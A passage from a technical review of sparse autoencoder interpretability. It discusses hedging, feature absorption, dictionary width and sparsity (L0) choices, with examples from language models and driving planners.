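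Chanin and colleagues also checked whether the blend was the best solution or a sign of poor training. They calculated the expected loss of a tied SAE for every blend of a general feature and a specific one that occurs only alongside it. They first set the general feature to be active alone 30% of the time and with the specific one 10% of the time, then swapped the two figures. In both cases a blend of the two features had the lowest loss, with or without a sparsity penalty, so more training would not remove the mixing. Without the penalty, the formula for $\theta$ puts the best blend 17 degrees from the general feature in the first case and 40 degrees in the second.

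Adding a second latent removed the hedging. With two latents for two features, the SAE recovered both features exactly, whether they were positively correlated or anticorrelated. This control shows that hedging comes from the shortage of latents, but it was an easy test because two features at right angles in 50 dimensions don't interfere with each other.

Cui and colleagues tested a harder case, with 200 features in 20 dimensions and an SAE with 200 latents. Individual latents still responded to several features unless the features were very rare. The interference described in the previous section causes this, and extra latents can't undo it. Cui and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adding latents levels off.

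Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a larger synthetic test in *SynthSAEBench*. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. They treated each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and scored it by F1, which is 1 for a detector with no false alarms and no misses. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect those features.

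When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs explained more of the variance but detected the features slightly less well. An SAE can therefore have a good reconstruction score even when its latents are mixed. The two studies share two authors, however, and the data in both follow their authors' assumptions about how features behave.

### Looking for hedging in language models

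Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If a narrow dictionary has blended a feature into an existing latent, giving that feature its own latent should pull it out of the old one. They trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy on the same text. For each original latent, they measured how much of the difference between its two decoder directions lay in the space spanned by the new latents. They subtracted the figure for 64 random directions and averaged over all original latents. The result, called the "hedging degree", should be near zero if there is no hedging.

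The experiments tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, with Llama-3.2-1b as a second model. The Gemma SAEs had between 128 and 65,536 latents, and the hedging degree was much higher in those with 4,096 or fewer than in the wider ones. It did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents, about 28 times the number of dimensions in Gemma's activation vectors. The layer and the number of active latents affected hedging much less than width did.

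One example shows what the measure is meant to detect. When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192, it came to respond to style sheets linked in the code of web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for such links. In a driving model, the equivalent would be a left-turn latent that changes when a separate latent for U-turns is added.

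The trend with width is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but a dictionary of 65,536 by only 0.1%. Because the measure averages over all the original latents, it would tend to fall with width even if every new latent drew on the same number of old ones. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so changes in old latents and the directions of new ones may overlap for reasons unrelated to hedging. The paper is a preprint that Shi and colleagues list as not peer reviewed. The argument from squared error is solid, but the amount of hedging in real dictionaries remains uncertain.

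### What a wider dictionary costs

The obvious remedy for hedging is to add latents, but a wide dictionary has problems of its own.

In feature splitting, several latents for special cases replace one latent for a general feature. For example, a wide dictionary might have one latent for braking behind a van and another for braking behind a bicycle, but none for braking in general. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the dictionary with about 1 million latents has a latent for monuments and popular tourist attractions, while the one with about 34 million has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they only illustrate the difference. Each split latent can be easy to interpret, but an engineer who switches one off will leave most of the general feature in place.

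Feature absorption is harder to notice. It affects a general feature and a more specific one that occurs only alongside it, such as braking and braking for a red light. Suppose the model represents them as directions $b$ and $r$ at right angles, so that a car braking for a red light produces $b + r$. With one latent for each direction, both activations would be 1, for a total of 2. But the SAE can point the specific latent along $(b+r)/\sqrt{2}$ and leave the general latent off. The reconstruction is still exact, and the total activation falls to 1.41, which reduces the sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption lets it use one of its $k$ active latents for another feature.

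The result is a "braking" latent that responds to braking for pedestrians and slow traffic but not for red lights. Chanin and colleagues describe the same effect in a language model, where a latent for cities in the United States might fail to respond to New York and Detroit because each has its own latent. A list of what activates the braking latent would look arbitrary, although the model itself may have a single braking feature.

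Absorption and hedging change the SAE's weights differently. Hedging adds the second feature to both the encoder and the decoder of a latent. Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder unchanged and subtracts the specific feature from its encoder, so that the latent stays off when that feature is present. Chanin and colleagues therefore measured hedging in the decoder. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but narrowing the dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging.

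Large dictionaries can also waste much of their width on dead latents, which never become active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, about 2% of latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The largest dictionary was therefore about 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. Latents were counted as dead if they stayed inactive over 10 million tokens of text, so some may represent something very rare. The researchers expected better training to reduce the problem.

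The main reason to accept these drawbacks of a larger dictionary is to capture rare features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that rarer concepts systematically need larger dictionaries before they get their own latents. If this holds for driving, a dictionary large enough to include U-turns may already have split common situations across many latents.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep general features intact in a wide dictionary. Training divides the latents into nested groups, such as the first 128, the first 512 and so on up to the full width $m$. Each group has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself. For a TopK SAE, the loss is

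$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \beta_j\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_j$ latents. In the original version every weight $\beta_j$ is 1.

The smallest group has too few latents for special cases, so it tends to learn general features. Training also penalizes absorption. If the small group's braking latent stayed off at red lights, the group could not represent braking there, because the latent for braking at red lights belongs to a larger group. But each small group is itself a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging.

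Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging and absorption by changing the weight on the inner group of latents. Their toy model had one general feature, active 25% of the time, and three specific features that each occurred in 15% of those cases. The inner group contained one latent. When all the weight was on the inner group, this latent mixed in positive amounts of the specific features, which is hedging. When the inner group had no weight, the encoder subtracted them, which is absorption. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled. Training began from the correct solution, so the experiment shows which way the loss pulls the latents, but not whether an SAE would find that solution.

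The balance also fails when the specific features differ in frequency. When they occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of cases, the best single weight was 0.17, which still left some absorption of the rarest feature and hedging of the most common one. Specific kinds of braking surely differ in frequency too, so a driving model would have the same problem.

Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, with 32,768 latents in five nested groups. SAEs that gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on measures of splitting and of how well single latents detect concepts. They also did better on one test of whether latents separate concepts, but SAEs with heavier inner groups did better on another test of much the same property, and the researchers could not explain why. In *SynthSAEBench*, ordinary Matryoshka SAEs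 had the best latents of the five types, although their reconstructions were relatively poor.

### Choosing a width for a driving planner

Motzkus and Bernhard compared dictionaries of different widths on GTRS, a planner that rates candidate paths with separate outputs for collisions, lane keeping, traffic lights and other parts of a driving score. With the SAE inserted, the planner rated each path from the reconstruction instead of the original vector. They trained and tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

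In addition to reconstruction, they measured how well the latents represent the car's own state. For speed, acceleration and the driving command (left, straight or right), ego correlation finds the latent that correlates most strongly with each variable and averages these correlations, ignoring their signs. Ego probing uses all the latents together:

$$S = 0.5\,F + 0.5\,R^2 - 0.2\,\max(0,\; a - a_{\mathrm{random}}).$$

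Here $F$ measures how well a linear classifier predicts the driving command, $R^2$ measures how well linear regression predicts speed and acceleration, and $a$ is a classifier's accuracy at identifying which recorded scenario a vector came from. The last term penalises dictionaries that memorise scenarios. The table gives the planner's driving score with the SAE inserted; without an SAE, the score is 0.524.

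| SAE | Latents | $k$ | Dead latents | Variance explained | Ego correlation | Ego probing | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.710 | 0.823 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.418 |
| TopK | 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.845 | 0.910 | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 99.0% | 0.801 | 0.893 | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.552 |
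| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 0% | 1.3% | 0.475 | 0.760 | 0.080 |
| Matryoshka | 128 | 32 | 19.5% | 98.1% | 0.560 | 0.841 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 23.8% | 99.0% | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 64 | 9.0% | 99.0% | 0.721 | 0.898 | 0.508 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 99.6% | 0.785 | 0.911 | 0.524 |

Motzkus and Bernhard chose the TopK SAE with 256 latents. They wanted enough latents for important features to separate, but thought a wider dictionary would scatter the car's state over many latents and memorise scenarios. Memorisation is a reasonable worry because NAVSIM contains several moments from the same scenario and repeated visits to the same places.

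The table supports this choice only weakly. From 64 to 256 latents, $k$ rises in step with width, so either could explain the improvement in the TopK rows. Only the change from 256 to 1,024 latents at $k = 64$ isolates width. With that change, ego correlation falls from 0.845 to 0.801 for TopK, as it would if the wider dictionary spread the car's state across more latents, but rises from 0.615 to 0.721 for Matryoshka. Doubling $k$ at 1,024 latents lowers the TopK figure by another 0.04, almost as much as the extra width did.

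The evidence for memorisation is also indirect. The TopK ego probing score falls by 0.017 between 256 and 1,024 latents at $k=64$. The penalty alone would produce this drop if scenario recognition rose by about nine percentage points, but slightly worse predictions of speed or the driving command could also produce it, and the combined score does not separate these causes.

Reconstruction is also slightly worse with 1,024 latents than with 256 in the same comparison. Width alone can't explain this, because the wider SAE could use the same 256 latents and leave the rest unused, so its lowest possible training error is no higher. Either training stopped short of the best solution, or the wider SAE overfitted and did worse on new data. More or better training might change the comparison.

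The driving score is an unreliable guide to the quality of the latents. It is lower with 128 TopK latents than with 64, even though 128 latents reconstruct the vector better. With 1,024 latents and $k = 128$, the planner scores higher using the SAE's inexact copy of the vector than using the original. Motzkus and Bernhard give one value per setting, without repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

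Matryoshka training brings no clear benefit on GTRS. Its driving scores are close to those of TopK at 256 latents and at 1,024 with $k = 64$. Its ego correlation is lower than TopK's everywhere except at 1,024 latents with $k = 128$. Hedging in the small inner groups could explain the low correlations, but nobody has tested this on GTRS. The 64-latent run explains almost no variance, and it probably failed, since the 128-latent run works well. The comparison at 256 latents is also not quite fair, because only about 195 of the Matryoshka latents ever became active.

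None of these measures shows whether a latent merges two driving actions. The two ego measures cover only direct inputs to the planner, which should be among the easiest things for an SAE to find. A dictionary can also explain 99.5% of the variance and still merge a rare manoeuvre with another action, because the rare manoeuvre contributes very little variance. A more direct test would take the latents that respond to two actions in the 256-latent dictionary and check whether the 1,024-latent dictionary separates those actions at the same $k$.

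The chosen dictionary appears to split at least one common situation across several latents. Motzkus and Bernhard found latents that all respond to a car ahead but differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Because the dictionary has only 256 latents, this splitting leaves fewer for rarer situations, which may share a latent or have none.

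## What happens when sparsity is too weak or too strong?

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix actions if the SAE uses too many or too few of them at a time. Both theory and toy experiments show that features mix when L0, the number of active latents, is too low as well as when it is too high, and that too low an L0 often does more damage. Lowering L0 is therefore not always safe, although researchers usually treat it as a trade-off that gives up some reconstruction quality for latents that are easier to interpret.

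### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong latents

Suppose a driving model represents braking for a light as $a = (1,0)$ and changing lane as $b = (0,1)$, and the two never occur together. The true dictionary has one latent for each. A rotated dictionary has three latents, $v_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$, $v_2 = (0.71, -0.71)$ and $-v_2$, and also rebuilds both actions:

$$a = 0.71\,v_1 + 0.71\,v_2, \qquad b = 0.71\,v_1 + 0.71\,(-v_2).$$

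The reconstruction is exact (0.71 is $1/\sqrt{2}$, rounded). Latent $v_1$ responds equally to braking and to lane changes, although the model represents them as perpendicular directions. The rotated dictionary needs $-v_2$ as a separate latent because latent activations can't be negative.

The other two latents are also misleading. The direction of $v_2$ is braking minus lane change, although it looks like a clean braking detector because it is active only when the car brakes. An engineer who increased its activation would push the model towards braking but also away from changing lane.

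Reconstruction error alone can't tell these dictionaries apart, so the choice depends on the sparsity rule.

| Sparsity rule | Quantity compared | True dictionary | Rotated dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 2$ | Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | Squared error | 0 | 0.5 |
| L1 penalty | Total activation | 1 | 1.41 |

With $k = 2$, the SAE can learn the rotated dictionary. With $k = 1$, the rotated dictionary's best reconstruction of braking is $0.71\,v_1 = (0.5, 0.5)$ or the equally inaccurate $(0.5, -0.5)$. The L1 penalty also favours the true dictionary, because the rotated one needs more total activation to produce the same reconstruction.

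This advantage depends on the actions rarely coinciding. If the car does both, the vector is $(1,1)$, which the rotated dictionary reconstructs using only $v_1$, with a total activation of 1.41. The true dictionary uses both of its latents, with a total activation of 2. The L1 penalty therefore favours the rotated dictionary when more than 41% of the inputs containing either action contain both. With $k = 1$, the threshold is one third.

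Cui and colleagues prove that, for features in superposition, an SAE with enough latents recovers the features exactly in the limit where they are so rare that practically only one is active at a time. Otherwise, an SAE can reconstruct the activation vector closely and still get the features badly wrong. In one of their examples, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE they derive as optimal returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The squared error is only 0.03 for the activation vector but 0.5 for the features.

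### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, study SAEs that have enough latents but may use too few of them at once. They compare an SAE's L0 with the "true L0", the average number of features active in one activation vector. They prove that if two features sometimes occur together and the SAE can use only one latent at a time, mixing the features gives a lower error than keeping them separate, even though each feature could have its own latent.

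In the turning and braking example from the previous section, for instance, if we keep the same assumptions but use two latents and $k = 1$, the best solution has a pure turning latent and a braking latent that points along 0.79 braking plus 0.62 turning.

| Situation | Share of vectors | Squared error, two pure latents | Squared error, mixed braking latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning only | 6% | 0 | 0 |
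| Braking only | 2% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Both | 4% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Average over all vectors | | 0.040 | 0.009 |

Mixing reduces the average error by 78%, but it is hard to notice from the clips that activate the braking latent, because all of them show braking, with or without a turn. The braking latent stays off when the car only turns, because the turning latent then has the higher score. Yet when the car brakes on a straight road, the reconstruction includes 0.49 of the turning feature. The turning latent is also inactive whenever the car brakes into a turn. With $k = 2$, the two pure latents would reconstruct every vector exactly.

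Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the proof to any number of features at right angles to each other. Suppose the SAE starts with the correct dictionary, and the latent for feature $i$ is then tilted slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. On inputs where both features are active but the sparsity limit keeps latent $j$ inactive, the tilted latent supplies some of the missing feature, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs the error rises, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always reduces the overall error, so training moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary.

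### Experiments with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic data with five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training mixed some of the first feature into the latents for the other four. When they made the correlations negative, training mixed in a negative amount of the first feature instead. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

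When features were uncorrelated, there was no mixing. This does not quite fit the proof, which predicts positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together, correlated or not. The mismatch is probably because the proof leaves out the decoder bias, which also prevented mixing between independent features in the hedging experiments.

Braking for a light and changing lane seldom coincide, so an L0 that is too low should give the braking latent a negative lane-change component rather than make it respond to both actions. An L0 that is too high can make it respond to both, because the rotated dictionary can mix actions that don't occur together. If an SAE fault makes one latent respond to two unrelated actions, weak sparsity is therefore a more likely cause than strong sparsity.

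A larger experiment compared the effects of too little and too much sparsity. The data had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, and each SAE had one latent per feature.

| L0 of the SAE | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed correlated features, and those for frequent features suffered most |
| 11 | All latents matched the true features |
| 18 | Some latents mixed features, but many were still correct |

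Lowering L0 from 18 to 11 made the latents purer, but lowering it further to 5 made them less pure. The damage is more widespread when L0 is too low than when it is too high, because mixing features then reduces the training loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. When L0 is too high, a mixed dictionary may reconstruct the data as well as the correct one, but mixing gives no comparable reduction in loss.

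Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lowest error at each L0. When L0 is below the true L0, this method would lead them to reject an SAE with perfect latents in favour of one that mixes features.

Further training also corrects the errors from too high an L0 more easily than those from too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11, and it learned the correct features. Another started at 2 and rose to 11, but many of its latents were still wrong at the end. If the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start too high and lower it.

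### Looking for the right L0

In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the angles between the latents' decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

$c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of latents. If several latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rises. In the 50-feature experiment, it was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the features had to overlap because they were squeezed into 40 dimensions.

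They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at many values of L0. They also used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a labelled concept from only a few latents. In both models, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best near that value. They found that most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100 and concluded that commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

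The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very low L0 values are harmful, but weaker evidence that 200 is correct. For one layer of Gemma, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range above that point, and the two measures agreed less well at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out bad values. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning in language models.

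The measure also can't detect when a whole dictionary has been rotated, because it depends only on the angles between latents, and rotation leaves those unchanged. In the example at the start of this section, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at right angles, just like the true directions $a$ and $b$. Only the extra latent $-v_2$, which points opposite to $v_2$, would raise the score.

A planner's engineers also cannot copy an L0 value from a language model, because the right L0 depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for 50 features, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. On average, about 7.6 of the 25 most frequent features are active at once, and these are the features an SAE of that width should learn. Even at that L0, hedging kept the latents from being clean. Width and L0 therefore have to suit each other, and correcting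 one does not fix problems caused by the other.

Very strong sparsity can also reduce the number of latents an SAE uses. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that dead latents took much longer to become active in SAEs with a lower $k$, and in some of these SAEs, some latents never did.

### How the choice of sparsity rule affects mixing

An L1 penalty shrinks activations. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and the best activation without a penalty is $s$. The SAE then chooses $z$ to minimise

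$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which gives $z = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a response of 1.0 becomes 0.8, and a response of 0.2 disappears.

Shrinkage can hide that a latent combines two features, though it doesn't itself combine them. If a latent would respond with 1.0 to lane changes and 0.2 to braking without the sparsity penalty, the penalty reduces the braking response to zero. The latent then appears to respond only to lane changes, although its direction may still contain both features.

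TopK avoids shrinkage, but it allows the same number of active latents on every input. An empty motorway probably involves fewer features than a busy junction. A fixed $k$ could therefore be too high for the motorway and too low for the junction, and both kinds of mixing could occur in the same dictionary.

BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $nk$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces this selection. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero. The version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used adds a training penalty that levels off as an activation grows. This comes closer to penalizing the number of active latents than their total activation, so it should shrink strong activations less than L1 does.

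Giving each latent its own threshold, as JumpReLU does, seems to help when L0 is too high. On Gemma, BatchTopK and JumpReLU were about equally bad at low L0, but JumpReLU's latents did much better in sparse probing at high L0. When BatchTopK's L0 was 750, some of its latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that BatchTopK's single threshold was too loose for some latents and too strict for others. In the toy model, JumpReLU also settled near the true L0 for a wide range of penalty strengths.

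They did not test plain TopK, which the driving and video studies use, but they expect it to behave like BatchTopK because the two are so similar. However, the two differ in whether $k$ can vary between inputs, and this one difference could matter when driving scenes vary widely in complexity.

These rules are hard to compare fairly because an L1 or JumpReLU SAE reaches a given L0 only indirectly, through a penalty whose effect is nonlinear. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to build a controller that adjusts the penalty during training. *ClasSAE* (2026) reports that, with about 380 active latents, JumpReLU explained 98.6% of the variance, BatchTopK 97.3% and TopK 97.0%. A "standard" SAE, presumably one with an L1 penalty, explained 89.9% with 346. These figures rank the designs by reconstruction and don't measure how pure their latents are.

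### How sparse are the SAEs for driving and video?

The SAEs in three studies of driving and video models differ greatly in the share of their latents that are active at once. SMTS is the single-camera planner that Gagvani and colleagues built.

| Study | Model | One activation vector covers | Latents | Active at once ($k$) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motzkus and Bernhard | GTRS planner | One candidate path | 256 | 64 | 25% |
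| Gagvani and colleagues | SMTS planner | One scene | 384 | 24 | 6.25% |
| Dokme and Vishwanath | Video encoders | One patch of video | 6,144 | 64 | About 1% |

Whether sparsity is too weak or too strong depends on how $k$ compares with the number of features active in one vector, and nobody knows that number for any of these models. We therefore can't tell from the share alone whether 25% is too weak or 1% is suitably sparse. The share also changes with dictionary width. If the GTRS dictionary had 1,024 latents and the same $k$, its share would fall to 6.25%, the same as for SMTS, although each vector would still use 64 latents. On Gemma, the suggested L0 of 200 is only 0.6% of the dictionary, yet most public SAEs have a lower L0.

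The three vectors also represent different amounts of the input. The SMTS SAE uses at most 24 latents for a whole scene, while the video SAEs use 64 for a single patch. This difference makes one study's sparsity value a poor guide for another, but it doesn't prove that 24 is too few, because a patch can carry information from the rest of the clip.

An average share also hides large differences between latents. In the SMTS dictionary, 125 of the 384 latents are active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, and one is active in more than half. The rest range from about 0.5% to 47%. Rarely active latents could represent rare situations, or they could be a side effect of a $k$ too small for them to be selected often.

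There is no strong evidence that any of the three values of $k$ suits the model. Dokme and Vishwanath took $k = 64$ from earlier work on SAEs and kept it fixed, which they list as a limitation. The GTRS sweep varied $k$ at a fixed width only for a width of 1,024 latents, not for the chosen width of 256.

Dokme and Vishwanath varied sparsity in a side experiment, using smoother selection rules in place of TopK. On DINOv2, as the average number of active latents rose from 1 to about 20, accuracy at classifying actions from the latents rose from 2.0% to 19.8%. Extremely strong sparsity therefore destroyed most of the information about actions. But the classifier could combine all the latents, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether any single latent was pure. Even the best of these SAEs also reconstructed the activations worse than a constant average would.

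A more direct test for a planner would be to hold the width fixed, train SAEs over a range of $k$ starting well above the current value, and look for the point where $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ begins to rise as $k$ falls. Planner data also come with labels for speed, steering and route, so researchers could check whether single latents detect these best near the same $k$. If a latent that responds to both braking and lane changes splits into two as $k$ is lowered towards that point, weak sparsity probably caused the mixture. If it still responds to both, the cause may be the dictionary's width or something the two actions share in the model itself.

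## When is a unit with several triggers really one concept?

A unit can also have several triggers because the model represents one property that the action labels don't name. For example, braking and changing lane have separate labels, but a slow car ahead often leads to one or the other. A unit that detects slow cars ahead would be active before both actions without being polysemantic.

Besides superposition, four things could explain why one unit responds to several driving actions: a shared cause, a continuous variable, a combination of actions, or a correlation in the data. These explanations predict different patterns of activation.

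### Four alternatives to superposition

A shared-cause feature is one property common to several labelled actions. For example, the car rotates left in left turns, left lane changes, left-hand bends and, where traffic keeps right, roundabouts. A unit that tracks this rotation should respond more strongly the faster the car rotates left, whatever the label. It should also respond late in a right lane change, when the car rotates back to the left to straighten out. There is no reason to expect a response at that moment from a neuron that merely stores left turns and left lane changes in superposition. The DINOv2 latent for flat surfaces, mentioned earlier, is a shared-cause feature from outside driving.

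A continuous variable can look like several features because people divide its range into labels. EgoManeuver's 10 km/h threshold for "Decelerating", for example, separates a car that slows by 9 km/h from one that slows by 11. A unit that tracks deceleration would respond almost equally to both. Its activation should vary smoothly with the change in speed, with no jump at the threshold.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may divide such a variable among several latents. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which character counts lie along a curve in activation space. Each latent covers one stretch of the curve, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds to one location. An SAE for a driving model could have a latent for speeds between 20 and 35 km/h, which would be active in turns, slow traffic and car parks. Its activation would rise and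 then fall as the car sped up, so a search for latents whose activation keeps rising with speed would miss it.

A conjunctive unit responds to a combination, such as a slow left turn, but not to either part alone. A clip of a slow left turn has both a lateral and a longitudinal label, so counting labels would make the unit appear to respond to two separate actions. But the unit would stay inactive in fast left turns and when the car slows down on a straight road. If a neuron instead adds up two separate features, each should activate it alone, and its response to both together should be roughly the sum of its responses to each.

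The last explanation is a correlation in the data. Cars queue at red lights, so a close car ahead predicts a red light. A unit that detects close cars would be active in most clips of waiting at a light, even if it ignores the light itself. Such a unit should stay off at a red light with an empty road ahead and come on behind a van that has stopped at a green one. If the training data contain no such exceptions, they can't show whether the unit detects the car or the light. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together. Nothing in such data would require a driving model to separate them either.

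### Three labels for faster motion

Some evidence of a shared cause in driving comes from models that process motion data instead of video. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner studied transformers that forecast road users' movements from their past positions and speeds, map data and traffic lights. They sorted continuous motion into three directions of travel based on the total change in heading, four speed ranges and three kinds of acceleration, with a further label for stationary objects.

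They then compared the models' activation vectors for opposite labels, such as low and high speed. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, to reduce the differences for each pair to a single "control vector". The low-to-high-speed vector was 11.5 degrees from the decelerating-to-accelerating vector and 10.9 degrees from the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector. Taş and Wagner explain that all three are associated with faster motion. A unit aligned with these vectors would appear to respond to three different things.

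Adding the acceleration vector to the activations also changed the forecasts. The model predicted that a car at an intersection would accelerate moderately when the vector was added at a large positive strength, and brake hard when the strength was negative.

The small angles are weaker evidence than they seem because principal component analysis keeps only the strongest direction of variation. If activations vary mostly with speed, several control vectors could align with speed for that reason alone. The vector from left turns to right turns was 122.6 degrees from the speed vector. If it represented only direction, we would expect an angle near 90 degrees, since right turns aren't generally much slower than left turns. The vectors therefore probably represent more than the properties they are named after.

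### Composition and superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note published by Anthropic, gives two reasons why a network may represent an object with several neurons. In composition, each neuron represents a property of the object, so a green square activates a "green" neuron and a "square" neuron. In superposition, features share neurons even if they are unrelated.

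A neuron that represents one concept can look polysemantic when the labels don't name that concept. The "green" neuron responds to green squares, circles and triangles, so an observer whose labels name only whole objects would list three triggers. Similarly, the leftward-rotation unit represents one component of the manoeuvres, but the action labels name only whole manoeuvres.

EgoManeuver's labels show how much the choice of code matters. Suppose its 16 lateral and 6 longitudinal actions can combine freely, giving 96 combinations, and each neuron is either on or off.

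| Code | Neurons needed | What one neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 96 | One combination, such as a decelerating left turn |
| Compositional | 22 | One action, in all its combinations |
| Superposition within each group of actions | 7 | Several lateral actions, or several longitudinal ones |
| Dense | 7 | An arbitrary set of combinations |

The third code uses three neurons for the longitudinal actions and four for the lateral ones, since four neurons can form 16 patterns. The dense code gives each of the 96 combinations its own pattern on seven neurons, which can form 128 patterns.

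A set of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ patterns, and Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for them. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so the network can store at most $m$ features. If only one feature occurs at a time, the network can store up to $2^m$ features, but later layers then need a nonlinear step to read them. Real features are usually in between, because they can combine but only a few are active at once.

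As in the toy models, superposition works better for the lateral actions, which exclude one another, than for turning and braking, which can happen together. So a shared cause or a conjunction is a more plausible explanation for a neuron that responds to both turning and braking than for one that responds to both U-turns and right branches.

The local code can also mislead researchers who use linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property from a weighted sum of activations. Olah notes that a probe could detect "red" in a local code even though no neuron or feature stands for red. In the driving version, a probe could detect left turns perfectly by adding the activations of the six neurons for left turns at different accelerations. A successful probe for an action therefore doesn't show that the model has a single feature for it.

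### Why combinations can be useful

Representing combinations with conjunctive units takes many neurons, but it lets later layers make distinctions that they couldn't make from a weighted sum of separate features. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) use the term for neurons whose response to a combination can't be predicted from their responses to its parts.

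A turning car has to cross oncoming traffic if it turns left where traffic keeps right, or right where traffic keeps left. Suppose neuron $s$ is 1 where traffic keeps left, neuron $t$ is 1 for a left turn, and a conjunctive neuron $c$ is 1 only when $s$ and $t$ are both 1.

| Traffic keeps | Turn | $s$ | $t$ | $c$ | Crosses oncoming traffic: $s + t - 2c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
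| Right | Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem, because the answer is yes when exactly one of $s$ and $t$ is 1. Without $c$, a linear readout has the form $\alpha s + \beta t + \gamma$ and should be positive only for the two crossing turns. Its values are $\beta + \gamma$ and $\alpha + \gamma$ for those turns, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ for the other two. Each pair sums to $\alpha + \beta + 2\gamma$, so the first pair can't both be positive while the second pair are both zero or negative.

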